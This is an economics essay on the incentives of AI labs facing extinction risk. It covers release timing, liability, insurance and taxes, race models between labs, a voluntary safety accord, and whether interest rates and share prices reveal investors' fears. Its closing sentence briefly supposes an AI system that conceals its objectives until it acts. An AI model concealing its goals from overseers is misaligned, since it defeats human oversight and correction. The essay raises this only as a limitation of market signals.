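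*Price of Intelligence* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025) models an AI firm that maximises the present value of its profits plus household welfare multiplied by a weight μ, minus a penalty for wage losses that its AI causes. With μ = 0.5, the value in the paper's main examples, the firm gives up $1 of profit if the economy as a whole gains $2. A firm with this weight charges less than one that maximises only profit, because lower prices let more people use AI. In the paper's simulation for the United States, a profit-maximising firm initially sets prices about 32% above its costs, compared with about 15% for a firm that also values economic efficiency.

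Lehr and Restrepo explicitly leave out existential risk, but we can still use the weight they give to other people's losses. A firm that counts those losses at 50 cents in the dollar would wait if it valued them at more than $13 trillion, or $1,625 a person. Concern for others also gives the firm a reason to hurry, since waiting delays the benefits to its users. If these benefits were worth $2 trillion, the threshold would double to $3,250 a person. Both sums are far less than what people pay to protect their own lives.

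The lab in the worked case would therefore choose to wait if it cared even a little about other people. If a lab with a public mission releases anyway, the likelier explanations are that it disputes the probabilities or expects a rival to go first. Restrepo sits on an Anthropic advisory council, and he and Lehr say they do not know how the heads of AI companies weigh such things in practice.

### What a correction would have to charge

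If concern for others is too weak to make the lab wait, the law can charge it for the risk. The charge must reduce the value of releasing now by at least $93 billion more than it reduces the value of waiting. The total charge depends heavily on its design. The figures in the table assume a discount rate of 12%.

| Correction | What it takes to make the owners wait |
|---|---|
| Damages after a near miss | Loss of the whole lab in every case, and a 32.5% chance of a near miss |
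| A premium or tax in proportion to the risk | $65 billion for each percentage point of risk |
| A fixed tax on release, whatever the date | $867 billion |
| A tax on release this year only | $93 billion |
| A tax that takes a fixed share of profits | No rate below 100% is enough |

Courts could not award damages after human extinction, so the law professor Gabriel Weil wants them to act on smaller accidents. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could pay for them. He proposes punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, when a smaller accident shows that the developer risked something far worse. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he identifies two obstacles in current American law: victims have to prove negligence,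 and courts can award punitive damages only within narrow limits. He would hold developers strictly liable, meaning that they would pay for the harm even if nobody could show that they had been careless.

One advantage of the negligence rule in Shavell's 1986 model is that a company that takes proper care owes nothing, so even a company with limited assets has a strong reason to take that care. But this requires a court to know what proper care is, and there is no agreed standard for a system that might cause extinction.

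In the worked case, near-miss damages would have to replace an expected charge of $325 billion, which is 5% of the $6.5 trillion above. If a release has a 10% chance of causing a near miss, the court would have to award $3.25 trillion each time. That is more than three times what the lab is worth, so the lab would be judgment proof for near misses too.

A court can take at most $1 trillion, so the near misses would have to be common. If each one cost the owners the whole lab, and a year's safety work made near misses a fifth less likely, as it does extinction, the chance of a near miss would have to be at least 32.5%, or 6.5 times the chance of extinction. Weil accepts the general point that liability cannot do enough if the disasters that worry people most are unlikely to produce near misses first.

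He also concedes that companies might prevent the smaller accidents, which serve as warnings, without making extinction much less likely. He would therefore make the punitive damages depend on how closely the two risks are linked, so that a company pays most for accidents whose prevention would also have reduced the risk of extinction. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) doubts that anyone could identify such accidents reliably, and expects the damages to give developers only a vague and noisy signal.

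Compulsory insurance has one great advantage over damages because the lab pays the premium before the disaster. Shavell's 2005 paper shows how this helps with ordinary accidents. A person with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to pay only $1,000 in damages. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. If the insurer can also see how careful the customer is, reducing the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points saves the customer $500 instead of $100.

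Few companies in this position would buy the insurance voluntarily, because part of the premium covers harm that they would never have to compensate, so the law has to require it. Trout (2024) proposes such a requirement in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, based on the model of nuclear power. AI developers would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, and would have to insure against that liability. In his 2025 article, he suggests a single specialised insurer, preferably owned jointly by the developers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the article.

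The amount of insurance that might be available would hardly change the result of the worked case. Suppose the lab has to insure itself for $100 billion, and the chance of a claim is 10% now and 8% after a year of safety work. A fair premium is $10 billion now or $8 billion in a year. In present value, waiting would save the lab about $2.9 billion in premiums but cost it $93 billion. A commercial insurer would also charge nothing to cover extinction, since it would never have to pay a claim.

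A government could instead set the premium high enough to make the owners wait. It would have to charge $65 billion for each percentage point of risk, or $325 billion for a release now and $260 billion for one in a year. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* favours a government scheme over punitive damages if the government can price the risk accurately. A government could not pay out after extinction either, but the charge would already have affected the lab's decision.

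The weak point of compulsory insurance is that it depends on accurate pricing. Shavell finds that when insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are, compulsory insurance can make those customers less careful, because the insurer bears part of the loss. Requiring a company to hold a minimum amount of its own assets may then work better for ordinary accidents, but it would not help with extinction. Anthropic has told investors that its own ability to measure alignment may decline, and an outside insurer is unlikely to measure it better. An insurer might have more influence by refusing cover until the lab had finished its safety work than by setting a price. If the law prohibited release without insurance, the lab would have to wait even if its owners calculated that release was worth the risk.

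A government could tax computing power, which might be easier to measure than risk. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists catastrophic risk among the harms that AI companies do not pay for, and argues that an efficient market would have to include such harms in the companies' costs. But in the worked case, a tax on the computing power that trained the system would not affect whether the lab waits, because the lab owes it either way. The tax could only discourage the lab from building the next system.

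A tax on the computing power that runs the system would rise and fall with sales, much like a tax on profits. If it took half of the lab's value, releasing now would be worth $475 billion and waiting about $429 billion, so the owners would still release. A fixed tax due on the day of release would favour waiting, because the lab could pay it a year later, but it would have to be $867 billion to persuade the owners to wait.

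Lehr and Restrepo object to taxes on AI for another reason, which is that a few powerful companies already charge more for it than it costs to provide, and a tax would raise the price further. Their objection concerns AI that carries no existential risk, so it does not settle whether to tax AI that does, but it shows that a broad tax would burden harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

The cheapest design is a tax that applies only if the lab releases this year. To make the lab wait, the tax would need to be just over $93 billion, somewhat more than the cost of two of the one-gigawatt data-centre campuses that Van Nieuwerburgh priced. A lab with Anthropic's finances could afford it, since Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion. To set the tax high enough, the government would have to know what the lab expects to earn. If the owners privately valued a successful release at $2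 trillion, waiting would cost them $186 billion, so they would pay the tax and release.

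## How competition raises the price a lab puts on delay

A year's wait costs the lab's owners $93 billion if no competitor takes the market in the meantime. Suppose instead that a rival has a similar system, that the first lab to release captures the whole market, and that the rival has a 50% chance of releasing immediately if the lab waits. Releasing now is still worth $950 billion, but waiting is worth only $429 billion, half of the earlier $857 billion, because the owners now have a 50% chance of getting nothing. Waiting also improves safety less, since the rival may release its equally dangerous system anyway.

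| | No rival | 50% chance that a rival releases first |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting, discounted at 12% | $93 billion | $521 billion |
| Cost of waiting, discounted at 1.4% | $3 billion | $477 billion |
| Chance of extinction if the lab waits | 4% | 4.5% |
| Extra loss from extinction that would make the owners wait, at 12% | $6.5 trillion | $73 trillion |

Cutting the discount rate from 12% to 1.4% removes almost the whole cost of waiting when the lab has no rival, but less than a tenth of it when there is one. With a rival, the owners would also have to care about strangers eleven times as much to prefer waiting. Even a 10% chance of losing the market nearly doubles the cost of waiting, to $179 billion.

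### A race through the takeoff period

The 50% is only an illustration. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the competition in more detail, with three labs that each choose how fast to develop their systems. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period:

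dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^0.5

K is the lab's computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes into capability research. The productivity of that research, φ(F), grows tenfold over the period because better models help to build their successors. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays the lab by only four months, from 18 months to 22, because the slower lab has more computing power by the time it reaches each level.

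The hazard rate, here per month, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger of using a model of a given capability, and k(F) is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the usual pace reduces the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%. Gan counts loss of control over AI as a catastrophe, so the risk in the model is broader than extinction.

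Delay gives safety research more time, but it also exposes the world to each dangerous model for longer. When labs race at full speed, one more month removes about 10.8% of hazard through extra knowledge and adds about 2.6% through longer exposure. Gan calls the net reduction, 8.3% after rounding, the value of a month. These percentages are in units of cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazard rates, so 8.3% means 0.083. At full speed the total is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe, and subtracting 0.083 lowers that chance to about 73%.

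### What a lab demands for a month's delay

In Gan's model, a catastrophe wipes out every lab. If none happens, each lab keeps a basic value, and one of them also wins a prize for commercial leadership. The prize makes up half of the industry's total value. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55% of the time instead of 33%.

A month's delay costs a lab 0.25% of its expected value through discounting and another 2.5% through worse odds of winning. If only one of the three labs slows down, only its own third of the industry's hazard falls. A month therefore has to be worth three times 2.75%, or 8.3%, before a racing lab will accept the delay. Gan calls this figure a hurdle, though it is an amount of risk and not a rate of return like a firm's hurdle rate. The general formula is

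minimum saving = r + (N − 1)r + (N − 1)κπ

where r is the monthly discount rate, N the number of labs, κ the effect of a month's lead on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's value.

| Part of the minimum saving | Formula | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25% |
| Harm to the other labs | (N − 1)r | 0.50% |
| The contest for the prize | (N − 1)κπ | 7.5% |
| Total | | 8.3% |

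If one rule set the same research share for all three labs, nobody would gain or lose a lead, and the labs would count the whole hazard. They would then accept any month of delay that cut the risk by more than 0.25%. The share that maximises their joint value lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. Gan counts only the labs' own stakes, so this result doesn't require them to care about the public. The 0.50% in the table is therefore a tiny part of the externality that a government would consider.

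Gan's discount rate of 3% a year is low for a private company. At the more realistic 12% that we have used for the lab's owners, discounting and the harm to other labs would together account for 3% a month. The contest would have to account for the other 5.3 percentage points, or nearly two-thirds of the total, compared with nine-tenths at Gan's rate.

### How far the split depends on its assumptions

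Gan also measures the contest's effect on the chance of catastrophe, and the result depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan first makes the prize independent of speed, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard that its own research adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard must gain three times as much safety before it will give up the same chance of winning.

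The assumed danger matters as much. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Minimum saving for a racing lab, per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Part of the gap that closes if the contest goes first | 91% | 69% |
| Part that closes if the contest goes second | 39% | 20% |
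| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

If the risk is below about 11.8%, Gan can explain the race without assuming that labs compete for a prize. At 5%, the figure in the worked case, a month's delay at full speed would remove only 0.31% of hazard. Even without a prize, labs would require 0.75% because of discounting and the harm to other labs, so they would still go at least this fast. At a 12% discount rate, even three labs acting together would not slow down, because they would require 1% a month. Someone who accepts the researchers' median of 5% should therefore not expect labs to become much more cautious if competition ended. Gan argues that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than such estimates, which also cover slower and safer futures.

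These inputs are assumptions, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, and chooses κ to produce that result. So the 7.5% is the amount of competition needed to explain an assumed speed, not evidence of how strongly real labs compete. If a lead mattered half as much, the labs would take 29 months and the risk would be 49%. If nobody learned anything from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, so racing labs wouldn't choose it and a common rule wouldn't require it.

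### Racing at a loss

In Gan's race, each lab still expects to gain from finishing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms may race even when they expect to end up worse off. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of intellectual work. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first, and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and AGI becomes more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that does it. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well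 participate" and hope to win.

The algebra is simplest in the model of Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which describes two players, each able to deploy AGI first. Let V be the value of a successful system, p the chance of catastrophe, I the cost of deployment and H what each player loses in a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

leader: (1 − p)V − pH − I

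follower: −pH

The expected loss pH appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever (1 − p)V exceeds I, however large H is. Suppose V is $1 trillion, p is 5%, I is $100 billion and H is $40 trillion. The leader expects to lose $1.15 trillion and the follower $2 trillion, so deploying has a negative expected payoff but is still $850 billion better than letting the other player deploy. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region", and it widens as H grows. The discount rate does not affect the result, because both payoffs arise from the same deployment at the same moment.

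A player who thinks its own system is safer has another reason to hurry. If it puts its own risk at 4% and its rival's at 5%, deploying first cuts the risk of a $40 trillion loss by one percentage point, which is worth $400 billion. The more it fears catastrophe, the sooner it deploys. A player who trusted its rival more than itself would hold back. Tan observes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified taking part in the race by citing their greater concern for safety.

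Tan proposes sharing the prize. If the follower received half of V, neither player would gain by going first. In the example, a follower's share of about 49% would be enough to delay deployment until it benefited the two players together. Companies would have to agree to this before they knew who was ahead, and a lab confident of winning would have little reason to sign.

### When a race does not follow

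Tan's cancellation depends on the rival deploying if the lab does not. If the lab's restraint leads the rival to wait too, the risk falls for both, and H matters again. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly disputes that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that people overestimate the prize.

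Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when restraint can survive between two firms that care only about profit. Each firm can change its speed at any time in response to the other. Safety improves at a fixed fraction g of the top development speed, and a disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The outcome depends on the hazard from racing:

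- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace;
- between that level and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep to a safe pace;
- above (1 − g)α, a safe pace is still an equilibrium, but racing regardless of the danger is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1 per unit of time. Between them, the threat of a race can keep both firms slow. Each firm keeps to the safe pace as long as the other does, and races forever if the other speeds up. When the hazard is very high, a leader slows down even if the follower never does, because a short period of safety is worth more to the leader than the lead it gives up.

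Discounting matters in this model, unlike in Tan's, because the danger grows as a race goes on. A firm with a lower discount rate gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years, so it is more willing to keep to a safe pace. If the hazard is the same at every distance beyond the safety level, the discount rate again doesn't affect the boundaries.

The models' results differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how a lab can respond to its rivals. Gan's labs each choose one research share and keep it, so they cannot punish a rival for speeding up. Tan's players make a single final decision. Real labs release new AI models every few months and watch one another closely, which is a reason to prefer Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a lab approaching a decisive lead might expect that no one could punish it later, and in that case Tan's model is closer to reality.

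Secrecy also weakens restraint. If safety advances at half the top speed of development, a firm that develops at top speed for six months while its unsuspecting rival keeps to the pace of safety gains a lead worth three months of top-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the labs could shorten the time before a rival notices. Gan finds that publishing all capability research immediately would slow the labs to the common-rule pace, because no lab could get ahead. In practice, labs would keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read the ones they published.

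All four models omit things that could change a lab's decision. Gan leaves out income from customers during the takeoff period, which might make a lab content to sell the AI models it already has. None of the four gives the owners' survival a separate value, although Tan's H could include it. They also treat each lab as a single decision-maker, whereas founders, staff and diversified shareholders have different amounts to lose.

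### Voluntary pledges

On September 29, 2026, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The one-page text calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. It sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Dario Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

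Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from a lead as before. The accord could still reduce the risk by increasing safety work, but it does not require any minimum spending on safety. If every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in the model would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the labs would also move more computing power into capability research. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to 4%.

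A voluntary pledge to slow down would fail in Gan's model. At the common-rule pace, one more month of delay reduces the hazard by only 0.25%, far less than the 8.3% a racing lab demands, so every signatory would want to speed up again. If one lab kept its promise anyway, its rivals would reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful that a credible commitment by one firm leads others to slow down. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is large enough compared with what each lab keeps anyway; otherwise they speed up.

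These incentives may explain why some heads of labs ask for regulation while continuing to race. A rule that applied to every lab would let each one slow down without falling behind the others. Critics suspect that such rules would mainly protect established companies. Concern for safety is hard to distinguish from self-interest here, because a rule that limits competition can both reduce the danger and raise profits.

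In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep a pledge without penalties if the danger is high enough and each side can quickly detect cheating. The accord's auditors might help detect cheating, but the accord does not require companies to publish the audit results. It allows the four layers to be made law later, which would make the audits compulsory but would still let each lab choose its own speed.

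## What market prices can and cannot say about extinction

In October 2026 Anthropic told investors that advanced AI might pose existential risks to humanity, and within a month they paid a record sum for its shares. The buyers may still have believed the warning, because an investor who does has nowhere safer to put the money. AI shares could therefore cost the same relative to other assets whether or not investors believe it. Interest rates are a better indicator of the risk, though many other things affect them too.

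### Why extinction cancels out of relative prices

An asset's price depends on what it pays in each possible future and on how much people will value money in that future. An extra dollar is worth more in a slump, when people are poor, than in a boom. If Y is the payoff and M the value of money (economists call it the stochastic discount factor), then

price = E[M × Y]

where E is again the average over possible futures.

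Suppose a bond pays $100 in ten years, and a share pays $200 if there is a boom and $50 if there is an equally likely slump. Let M be the value today of a dollar received in ten years, which is 60 cents in the boom and 90 cents in the slump. The bond costs 0.5 × 0.60 × $100 + 0.5 × 0.90 × $100 = $75, and the share costs $82.50 by the same method. After extinction nobody is left to spend the money, so M is zero and neither asset is worth anything.

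| Chance of extinction within ten years | Price of the bond | Price of the share | Share price / bond price | Yearly interest on the bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $75.00 | $82.50 | 1.10 | 2.9% |
| 5% | $71.25 | $78.38 | 1.10 | 3.4% |
| 50% | $37.50 | $41.25 | 1.10 | 10.3% |

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows that the chance of human survival cancels out of the price ratio of any two assets that pay on the same date, because it multiplies both prices. The ratio therefore depends only on what investors expect if humanity survives.

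Shareholders' capped losses affect market prices in the same way as they affect a lab's own accounts. In the worked case, investors who learned that the lab was about to release its system would value its shares 5% lower because of the risk of extinction, and they would have the same reason to value a supermarket chain's shares 5% lower.

The chance of extinction does not cancel out when the assets pay at different dates. A steady hazard rate of 1% a year takes about 10% off the value of a payment due in ten years and 26% off one due in thirty years. Shares pay far into the future, so the same hazard would cut a price of 40 times next year's profit to about 29 times, by the formula for steadily growing profits. But one extra percentage point of expected growth would restore the old price.

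### Bullish in the face of nuclear war

Peter Berezin, chief global strategist at the investment research firm BCA Research, applied this logic in his advice to clients in 2022. He put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war in the coming year at 10% but still told them to "stay bullish on stocks". If a missile is on its way, he wrote, "the size and composition of your portfolio becomes irrelevant", so from a purely financial perspective investors should "largely ignore existential risk".

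A columnist in the Daily Maverick agreed that nobody can hedge against an apocalypse but rejected the conclusion. A share is worth the present value of its future dividends, so a chance that there will be none should lower its price. The columnist suspected that investors had not allowed for the danger and that an "apocalypse-denial bubble" had formed.

Berezin is right about which assets to hold, and the columnist is right about what they should cost. A share that would be worth $100 without the danger should sell for about $90. If it still sells for $100, its owner gains nothing by exchanging it for a long-term government bond, which is also overpriced because, as the columnist points out, even the safest governments would default. Exchanging it for cash pays off only if other investors get scared before a war starts and the share falls to $90. Otherwise, the owner can benefit from knowing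 about the danger only by spending the money now.

### Where the risk could appear

People who expect to die soon have less reason to save. If many of them think this way, lenders become scarce and borrowers have to offer more interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, express the argument in one equation:

r = ρ + g/σ

In the equation, r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), g is the growth of consumption and 1/σ is the curvature of utility. This is the Ramsey rule, used here to explain the rates that lenders and borrowers agree on. In this version, ρ includes the yearly chance of extinction as well as pure time preference. If ρ is 1%, σ is 1 and consumption grows by 1% a year, the interest rate is 2%. Raising the yearly chance of extinction by one percentage point raises the interest rate to about 3%.

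We can use this to convert some of the estimates of extinction risk into interest rates. The last column assumes that all investors share the estimate and that the rate would otherwise be 2%.

| Estimate | Hazard rate per year | Addition to the real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% by 2100 | 0.07% | 0.07 points |
| 10% within ten years | 1.05% | 1.1 points |
| 70% within three years | 33% | about 50 points |

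Nobody knows how extinction risk has varied over time, so Chow and his co-authors could not test its effect directly. They cite studies of individuals instead. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The people in these studies could still save to leave money to their children. Extinction would remove that reason too, so its effect should, if anything, be stronger.

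The evidence on growth is more direct. Chow and colleagues compared ten-year real interest rates with professional forecasters' ten-year growth forecasts, using surveys covering 89 countries. For inflation-linked bonds, one extra percentage point of expected growth went with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. In a larger sample, where they had to subtract expected inflation from ordinary interest rates, the figure was about 0.2 points. Expected growth accounted for up to 27% of the variation in the rates on inflation-linked bonds but only about 1% in the larger sample. Real rates are therefore related to expected growth, but too weakly for anyone to infer a growth forecast from a bond yield with much precision.

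### Fast growth has the same effect

A high real interest rate could mean that investors expect to die soon or that they expect to be much richer, since either expectation gives them little reason to save. With the same values of ρ and σ as before, growth of 30% a year would raise the real rate to 31%.

In an earlier blog post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish built a model in which transformative AI has a 2% to 4% chance of arriving each year. When it arrives, it either raises growth to 30% a year or kills everyone. With a 15% chance of extinction on arrival, the thirty-year real interest rate is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if nobody expects such AI. Raising the chance of extinction on arrival from zero to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

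The range is narrow because rapid growth also makes an extra dollar worth much less to people. After ten years of 30% growth, they are almost 14 times as rich, and with σ at 1 they value an extra dollar at about a fourteenth of what they do today. Long-term rates may therefore help show whether investors expect transformative AI, but they are little help in telling whether investors expect utopia or extinction.

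Real rates have risen since the blog post appeared. The US ten-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and 2.91% on December 2, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). This rise of 1.3 percentage points is slightly more than a 10% risk of extinction within ten years would produce, but there are several explanations that don't involve extinction. In *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026), Robertson points to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), Brooks blames government deficits, because long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell in early November. In Maresca's model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), a household's share of the AI workforce depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and this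 alone raises interest rates substantially beforehand.

Fear of extinction should raise yields, but other fears about AI can lower them. On October 15, 2026, the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 0.09 percentage points despite two reports of higher inflation than investors had expected. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) attributes the fall to worries about AI and growth.

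### What happened to yields when labs released new models

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi examine how yields on long-term US government bonds moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new model. Yields fell around these dates, on average by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. If the new models had led investors to expect either faster growth or extinction, the equation in Chow et al. implies that yields should have risen.

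Many other events moved bond prices in those years, so Andrews and Farboodi tested in several ways whether the fall could be due to chance. In one test, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each calendar year as the real releases, and checked how often yields moved as much around those dates. In another, they kept the real dates but shifted the series of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction.

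They also separated the releases by their effect on a forecast at Metaculus, a website where the public predicts future events. The forecast date for general AI moved closer after 17 releases and further away after 13. They then used a rank correlation to test whether yields fell most when the date moved closer by the largest amount. The table gives the p-values, adjusted for the number of different bonds tested. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the releases had no effect.

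| Test | Three weeks either side of release | Six weeks either side |
|---|---|---|
| All releases, random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All releases, shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Releases that brought the forecast closer, random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Releases that brought the forecast closer, shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Rank correlation | 0.003 | 0.441 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter period and much weaker for the longer one. Yields did not change significantly around the 13 releases that moved the forecast date further away. Leaving out any one release makes little difference, but leaving out certain sets of two or three makes the result statistically insignificant.

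Andrews and Farboodi use a simple model with one typical investor to infer what investors might have believed. In the model, an average release lowers either the growth investors expect by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance they see of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or does some of both. An extreme outcome can be either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. If only the chance of an extreme outcome changed, it would fall by 2.93 points over 30 releases. Investors would have had to begin with a yearly chance at least that high, or about 26% per decade, and then become much less fearful (or less hopeful) while AI improved rapidly. This is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi concede that the estimates may seem surprisingly large.

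The price-ratio result is a check that requires fewer assumptions. If extinction becomes more likely, an ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-protected one that mature on the same day should lose the same share of value. Around the releases, however, ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to protected ones at maturities of about nine years or more. A change in extinction risk alone cannot explain this. Investors may have lowered their inflation forecasts.

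There are other explanations for the fall in yields, and some of them are compatible with higher expected growth:

- AI may enrich people who own shares while wage earners, who hold more of their savings in safe bonds, fall behind and save more as a precaution. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a newer model by Maresca along these lines. Growth rises from 2% to 11% in the model while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero.
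- The economist Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and they save a large part of their gains.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi doubt this one, because the price of insurance against an American default hardly moved around the releases.

None of these explains why yields fell after good news about AI progress but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the bad news was not really bad. Even around the 13 releases that moved the forecast date later, forecasters on average became slightly more confident that human-level AI would arrive before 2040.

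Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" in response to an earlier version of the paper, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version concludes that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Either way, the falling yields give little reason to think that each new model made investors more afraid of extinction.

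### AI shares and AI news

Chow and colleagues regard share prices as a worse guide to investors' views of AI than interest rates. Extinction would make shares worthless, while fast growth would raise both profits and the rate at which investors discount them. A government might also take over a lab that built transformative AI, depriving the lab's shareholders of the profits.

In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) finds that extinction risk can nevertheless change one relative price. AI agents wrote most of the paper, but Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface. There he admits to several flaws, including an incorrect proposition about when people would want to halt AI. The finding, which concerns share prices, does not depend on that proposition.

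Chen's model assumes a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI that raises total output by half but cuts ordinary investors' consumption by a quarter. AI shares pay especially well in that event, so investors buy them as insurance and drive up their price. If the yearly chance is 1% and nobody dies, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times, a ratio of 2.0. If a fifth of singularities kill everyone, the multiples drop to 20.5 and 12.0, and the ratio drops to 1.7.

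This is consistent with the price-ratio result, which holds only if extinction leaves the odds among the surviving futures unchanged. In Chen's model, extinction changes those odds because it replaces some of the futures in which AI shares would have paid off. But investors cannot infer the risk of extinction from the premium, because the ratio is also 1.7 if singularities never kill anyone and their yearly chance is 0.8%.

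Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, asks whether shares that react more strongly to news about AI risks earn different returns. She collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 and sorted their topics into the seven categories of an MIT risk database. Only four categories produced a usable measure of the news: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Only the misinformation measure was reliably linked to returns. The shares most sensitive to misinformation news earned about half a percentage point a month more than the least sensitive, after adjustment for other risks. Peaks in the misinformation measure mostly coincided with news about AI regulation, so it may have captured policy uncertainty.

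Shen's category for AI safety and system failures produced no usable measure, so her results are not evidence about extinction. A better measure might not have helped much, because her method compares some shares with others and extinction would destroy them all. At most, the method could detect differences in how companies would fare before extinction or in response to new safety laws.

### Are calm markets reassuring?

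The case for trusting the market is that anyone who spots a mistake can profit from it. Chow and colleagues estimated that if investors underestimated how soon transformative AI would arrive, bets against long-term US government bonds could earn about $1 trillion in total. They assumed that real rates would rise by three percentage points, cutting the value of the $17 trillion of privately held bonds by about 12%, or $2 trillion. Roughly half of that loss would fall on bonds with more than ten years to maturity. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano once wrote that he had made such a bet.

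Investors have also been good at working out government secrets. After the United States announced its hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, the shares of lithium producers rose 461%, and the economist Armen Alchian inferred from this that the bomb contained lithium.

A bet against bonds, however, pays only if other investors become alarmed while there is still time to collect. If extinction comes without warning, the person who predicted it earns nothing. If neither the disaster nor the alarm comes, the bet costs interest every year. Chow and his co-authors acknowledge this problem but think it arises only if the catastrophe is very sudden and investors are unusually inattentive. Their reply is fair for AI that gradually transforms the economy, since interest rates would rise along the way, but it is less convincing for a system that conceals its objectives until it acts.

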